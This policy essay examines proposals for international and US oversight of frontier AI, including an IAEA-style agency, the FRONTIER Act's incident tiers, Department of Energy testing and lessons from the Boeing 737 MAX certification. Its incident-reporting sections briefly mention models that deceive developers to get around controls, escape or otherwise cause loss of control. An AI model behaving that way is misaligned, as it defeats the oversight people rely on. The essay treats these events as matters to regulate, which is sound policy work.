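Copied weights are the closest equivalent in AI to a bacterial culture. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy it and leave the original where inspectors expect it. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

New algorithms leave even less for inspectors to find, because a researcher can carry one to a new employer in memory. They also increase what a data centre can train with the same number of chips. At g = 3, an inspected data centre could train a model next year that would take three times as many chips today. A chip threshold would therefore have to be divided by three every year to cover the same models, whereas nuclear inspectors' 8 kg threshold needs no such adjustment.

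Internal use is hard to distinguish from ordinary business. A company can use the same chips to answer customers, run experiments or host agents that write its code, and these uses look much alike from outside the building. Inspectors would need the company's logs, which contain some of its most valuable secrets. Training may also spread across many sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but a method that worked for much larger ones would reduce the need for a single huge data centre and make secret training runs harder to detect.

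### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of the technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz cites critics, including Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, and Sepasspour, who object that nuclear weapons are one kind of weapon while AI has uses throughout the economy. Others point out that software is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than institutions can. Chesterman and Bodini add that governments have no shared view of AI's danger comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

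Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Policymakers can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from plans that failed and use the precedent to start discussing ambitious ideas. For example, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't show that an inspectorate would work, which requires the technologies to be similar in the particular respects on which inspection depends. Hatz also selected works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, so her review can't show how many experts reject the comparison altogether.

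The critics' doubts about inspection are justified for weights and algorithms but less convincing for training, which needs chips, buildings and electricity. Baker, whose study Hatz discusses, argues that verification could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already handled, if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance. Ansari's timetable suggests that governments have little time to develop them.

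### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

Belfield sets out a gradual route to an International AI Agency. National institutes would test models and share their methods, summits would turn these into common standards, and the agency would monitor compliance before it tried to inspect data centres. A separate agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to countries without a certified system of regulation. Members would therefore have a strong reason to stay, and the few countries that supply the chips could punish a violation without waiting for the Security Council.

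That power is also the plan's main political problem, because countries without chip factories could see the plan as another bargain written by those who already have the technology. A country that makes enough of its own chips could ignore the threat. Belfield would have the agency both promote and police AI. The IAEA has a similar double role, but the Atomic Energy Commission's history is a reason for caution.

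The case for the plan depends on progress coming mainly from ever larger training runs, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken it. Both have advanced since 2024. The first stage is also less secure than it looked, because Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to Britain's testers.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want a "Compute Pause Button" that would block any run above a set size. It would combine a chip registry, licences and limits built into chips. They acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready. Their aim has support inside the industry. In July 2026, Fortune reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary.

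An international agency could start with today's methods by keeping a register of chips, checking declared data centres against their electricity use and visiting them. This would make a very large secret training run risky for a government that had joined. It would give little assurance about stolen models or about what a declared company does with its models in-house, so national inspectors with access to the logs would have to cover those.

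### The Manchester Compact

Britain plans to seek an international agreement on AI when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said the proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

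The G20 is a sensible place to start because the United States, China and the European Union all belong to it. But it works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, isn't a member, so a chip registry would need a separate arrangement. Common rules on reporting incidents look easier to agree on than inspections, since they require no new hardware and no foreign visitors.

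The value of the "independent checks" depends on who chooses the checker and whether a company or government can refuse. If Britain waits for the Compact before passing a law, it will be asking other countries to accept checks that it can't yet require at home.

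## Proposals for a US regulator and the precedents they follow

The US government can't require independent checks either. Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Several would create a regulator, mostly modeled on those in nuclear safety, finance or aviation. None has become law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

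### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into three tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Report incidents and publish a report with each new model |
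| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Register, follow a published safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent in the same period | Accept continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

Suppose that the imaginary company's $430 million run took up the same share of its research spending as final runs did at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. Its total would then be:

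$430 million ÷ 22.6% ≈ $1.9 billion

$430 million ÷ 9.6% ≈ $4.5 billion

Under the federal bill, a company would count as large once it had $50 million in sales. California's threshold is $500 million in a single year, so the federal bill would cover younger companies. A laboratory with no sales would avoid the heavier duties, however much it spent.

The yearly auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework, as in Illinois. The licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework is good enough, including for internal use. At least every six months, it would send its findings to officials and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes before officials saw them.

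The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does.

| Event | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights | Reportable if death or injury follows | Always reportable |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| A developer loses control of a model | Reportable if death or injury follows | Always reportable |
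| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Reportable if this materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests for deception | The same |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |

Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, and probably many of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to California. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so companies would again have to decide for themselves whether a minor escape qualifies. As in California, the June result on biological weapons would not count as an incident, and officials might not read about it until September.

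Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that officials would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events. The bill sets the same minimum harm for a catastrophic risk as California does. The Hugging Face intrusion might not have met that minimum, so officials could have read about it within three days and still lacked the power to halt the tests.

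A less obvious weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This limit was presumably meant to reassure smaller companies, but as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it to cover them.

### What the licensed verifiers have in common with accountants

The bill's design comes from the auditing of company accounts, as its wording shows. Verifiers would look for a "material weakness", and a "lead assessment partner" would sign the report. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to register and inspect the auditors of listed companies, much as the Under Secretary would license verifiers.

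Financial auditing depends on detailed accounting standards, so two auditors who look at the same books should reach similar conclusions. AI verifiers would have no such standards at first, and each would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's plan for a federal framework rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist.

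Investors can also sue an auditor who approves false accounts. The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. It takes this standard from a law that shields the makers of emergency vaccines. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. The remaining threat to a verifier would be losing its licence, which it could avoid by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

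The standard itself is hard to apply. A developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose that a model would save 10,000 lives a year through medical research but add a 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people:

10,000,000 × 0.1% = 10,000 expected deaths a year

The two sides balance at a probability of 0.1%, so the verdict depends on whether the true probability is slightly above or below that. In the dispute over the ferret experiments, expert estimates of a similar probability differed by a factor of more than a million. The sponsors respond by requiring verifiers to explain how their methods will keep pace with technology, and by letting the Under Secretary set minimum requirements. This avoids writing bad methods into law, but it leaves the decision about whether the probability is low enough to people who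 can't yet measure it.

The House sent the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's page for the bill. Neither chamber is known to have voted on it since.

### Federal preemption of state laws

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The proposal also covered matters such as the effects of AI on jobs and gave developers 15 days to report incidents, but it remained a draft. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), its most disputed provision would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years. Members of both parties objected, and the Republican congressman Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter"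 (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

The FRONTIER Act would restrict state law on fewer subjects but with no time limit. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. That would displace most of what the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do, though companies and states might dispute whether existing duties count as "new". States could still enforce general laws, so California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue. State attorneys general could also request the federal reports and sue for the federal penalties.

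Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Fifty different laws would be a serious problem, but New York's law is currently close to California's, and the companies concerned can afford to comply with both. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories wrote that Congress should not eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

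Nuclear power offers a precedent for preemption. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors, although the Supreme Court held in 1983 that California could refuse new plants for economic reasons. In return for giving up this power, states got a federal regulator that licenses every reactor and keeps inspectors on site. The FRONTIER Act offers them much less. It also does not delay preemption, but it would give large developers a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. States might therefore lose their rules months before the federal ones applied.

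### Testing at the Department of Energy

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill would have the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design and maintain America's nuclear weapons, test AI models. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to take part in the testing before releasing it, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The penalty for releasing a model without taking part would be at least $1 million a day.

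The Department of Energy's laboratories have staff with security clearances, powerful computers and knowledge of weapons, so they could judge whether a model's advice about a bomb was correct. They have less experience building frontier models or judging whether one would deceive its developer. The department also uses AI to speed up scientific research, in partnership with several companies it would test. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors.

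The bill would require companies to take part in the programme, but it doesn't set a standard that their models must meet. Even if the department reported that a company's model helps novices make biological weapons, the company could still release it. The senators treated the programme partly as a way to gather evidence, since the department would recommend a permanent system to Congress within about a year. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and hasn't become law.

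Other proposals focus on stopping a model. A bipartisan House bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). In September, senators were discussing a law requiring developers to take reasonable steps against harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and to override state laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that calls for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines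 six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

### Hazard levels and examiners inside companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy document from November 2026, borrows most openly from nuclear and biological oversight. It names no author, so readers can't tell which interests or legislators support it. No bill is known to have adopted it.

The document would give federal agencies six months to publish a scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. It cites as precedents the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear buildings and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A nuclear building's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which staff can measure. Biosafety levels are a better comparison for AI, because experts assign them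 by judging how easily a germ spreads, how ill it makes people and whether doctors can treat it. Experts can judge this because they have seen the diseases, whereas the agencies would have only a few loss-of-control incidents to learn from. The document proposes testing the scale against those incidents.

Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as inspectors do at nuclear plants and large banks, with full access to facilities and models. California's system has no equivalent. In the imaginary case, a federal examiner could read the June result the same day.

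However, the document doesn't explicitly give anyone the power to stop a model. Resident inspectors are effective at nuclear plants because the NRC can close the plant. In banking, by contrast, Federal Reserve supervisors identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank but didn't force it to fix them, and 31 of their findings were unresolved when the bank failed in March 2023.

The framework also covers AI in weapons and intelligence work. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and could be liable for harm if they concealed those risks. This part copies the Pentagon's rules for new weapons and would apply to only a small share of the uses of frontier models.

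| Question | FRONTIER Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | November framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would check? | Auditors and licensed verifiers | The Department of Energy | Federal examiners inside companies |
| What could officials compel? | Safety frameworks, incident reports and access for verifiers | Participation in tests, with code and weights on request | Full access to facilities and models |
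| Who could stop a model? | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | Nobody, if the developer takes part | Not specified |
| Which older system does it copy? | Auditing of company accounts | Nuclear weapons laboratories | Nuclear and biological safety, bank supervision and weapons procurement |
| Status in December 2026 | In committee since July 2026 | In committee since September 2025 | No known bill |

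### A regulator run by the industry

Congress could also let AI companies write and enforce common rules under government supervision, as American stockbrokers do through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members, and it took its present form in 2007 under a law from 1938. It writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, examines the firms, and can fine or expel them.

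The state controls FINRA more closely than it controls INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspectorate. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join FINRA, so it can't leave to avoid a rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most rule changes and can overturn penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body can't make the final decision. An AI equivalent of FINRA would need a government agency with enough expertise to overrule it.

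This system has failed badly even with the SEC above it. In 1994, two economists noticed that dealers on Nasdaq hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. FINRA's predecessor had not stopped them, and in 1996 the SEC censured it and found that the dealers had too much influence over it. The economists could spot the pattern because prices were public. Outsiders would have much more trouble finding a similar arrangement among AI companies, whose test results are mostly private.

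FINRA's size also protects it to some extent, since no single broker pays for most of the budget. Only six companies signed the White House accord on AI, and one of them mainly makes chips. In a body that small, each member could threaten to withhold money or staff, and direct competitors could easily use the rules they agreed on to keep out new companies. Self-regulation could still work for technical matters such as scoring safeguard bypasses, where the companies have the expertise and an agency could check the result.

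### Certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. The closest American precedent is aviation. No airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf.

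The Boeing 737 MAX tested this arrangement. Boeing gave the aircraft software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it had risen too far. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and important FAA staff didn't know. The FAA had meanwhile handed more of the work to Boeing. It delegated 28 of 87 certification plans at first, and 79 of 91 by November 2016:

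28 ÷ 87 ≈ 32%

79 ÷ 91 ≈ 87%

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off the plane's MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar fault, killing 157.

Aviation rules generally allow a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose that a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 hours. The chance per hour is:

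one sensor: 10^-5

two independent sensors at once: 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10

Two sensors would meet the standard, while one would miss it by a factor of 10,000. The aircraft had two, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had classed a false activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. That assumption was a bigger problem than the arithmetic, and the FAA had largely left Boeing to check it.

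After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the 737 MAX fleet, if left unmodified, could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded them on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China and the European Union had done so. The FAA had evidence of the danger and the power to stop the aircraft, but it hesitated, as the NRC had at Davis-Besse.

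In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. An AI regulator that relied on developers' tests would need similar rules, especially one requiring developers to report changes they make to a model after testing it.

Certification would also be harder to apply to AI. Flying has become very safe under this system, partly because engineers can calculate the risk of a whole aircraft from the known failure rates of its parts. Nobody can do that for a neural network. A tester who wanted the same assurance from trials alone would need about:

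3 ÷ 10^-9 = 3 billion trials without a failure

The developer might change the model several times before the trials ended. Certification could still be useful for checking specific safeguards, such as filters for biological weapons, but the tests would fall far short of justifying a certificate for a whole model.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

Anthropic has asked legislators for more over time. In July 2025, it proposed requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and test summaries and to protect whistleblowers, much as California later did. In November 2026, Amodei called for laws on embedded evaluators and the pace of development, which would go beyond the FRONTIER Act.

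OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release, support for independent assessments, and government measures to help companies slow down together. It also proposes security requirements for developers, the services that run models, and users. These requirements would apply well beyond frontier developers, though the incident OpenAI cites in support began in its own laboratory.

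A company's support for regulation is weak evidence of whether the regulation is good. It is more useful to know whether the company supports giving someone else the final decision. Anthropic accepts that officials should be able to block an unsafe release, and Microsoft would let governments keep "authority over requirements".

### Objections to a federal regulator

**Capture.** Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their verifiers. If three verifiers shared six large clients equally, one that lost a client over a harsh report would lose half its income. The bill has conflict-of-interest rules, lets officials order extra assessments and requires Congress's auditors to report yearly on whether verifiers remain independent. These measures would help, but developers would still choose their verifiers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation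 Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned evaluators to companies, a developer couldn't choose a lenient one.

**Political misuse.** The commerce secretary would make the final decision on emergency orders and appoint the Under Secretary who advises on them. A president who disliked a company could therefore press one official to act. The sponsors have clearly learned from the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The secretary would have to tell Congress within three days, give the company the evidence at a hearing and normally let it correct the problem first. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

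These limits have gaps. An official could give a different reason, such as the risk that foreign spies would use the model, which was one of the grounds for the June order. Courts could review a provisional order only on claims that the law itself or the secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. A company that suspected retaliation might have to wait up to 45 days, more than twice as long as the June order lasted. An independent commission would offer more protection, though the president dismissed a member of the NRC in 2025.

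**Cost and large firms.** Regulation can entrench big companies if only they can afford it. One of the sponsors replies, in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, that tying the duties to research spending lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". The figures support this. Even if a verifier assigned 20 people at $500,000 each, the yearly cost to a very large developer would be at most about:

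$10 million ÷ ($10 billion ÷ 3) = 0.3% of its AI spending

Delay is a more plausible burden than fees. A developer might wait months for one of the few licensed verifiers, and established companies would probably have already hired the best ones.

**Competition with China.** American rules could slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on. Reports and audits would cost the companies little time, since they could continue training meanwhile. An emergency order is different. A provisional order followed by one final order could hold a model back for:

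45 + 90 = 135 days

That is a long time in this industry, but it would apply only to a model that officials had found to pose an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill also covers foreign developers that do business in the United States, although American auditors would have little chance of inspecting a data centre in China. A Chinese company could therefore formally comply with much less scrutiny than an American one. The FRONTIER Act does not solve this problem, and only an international agreement or a ban on uninspected models could.
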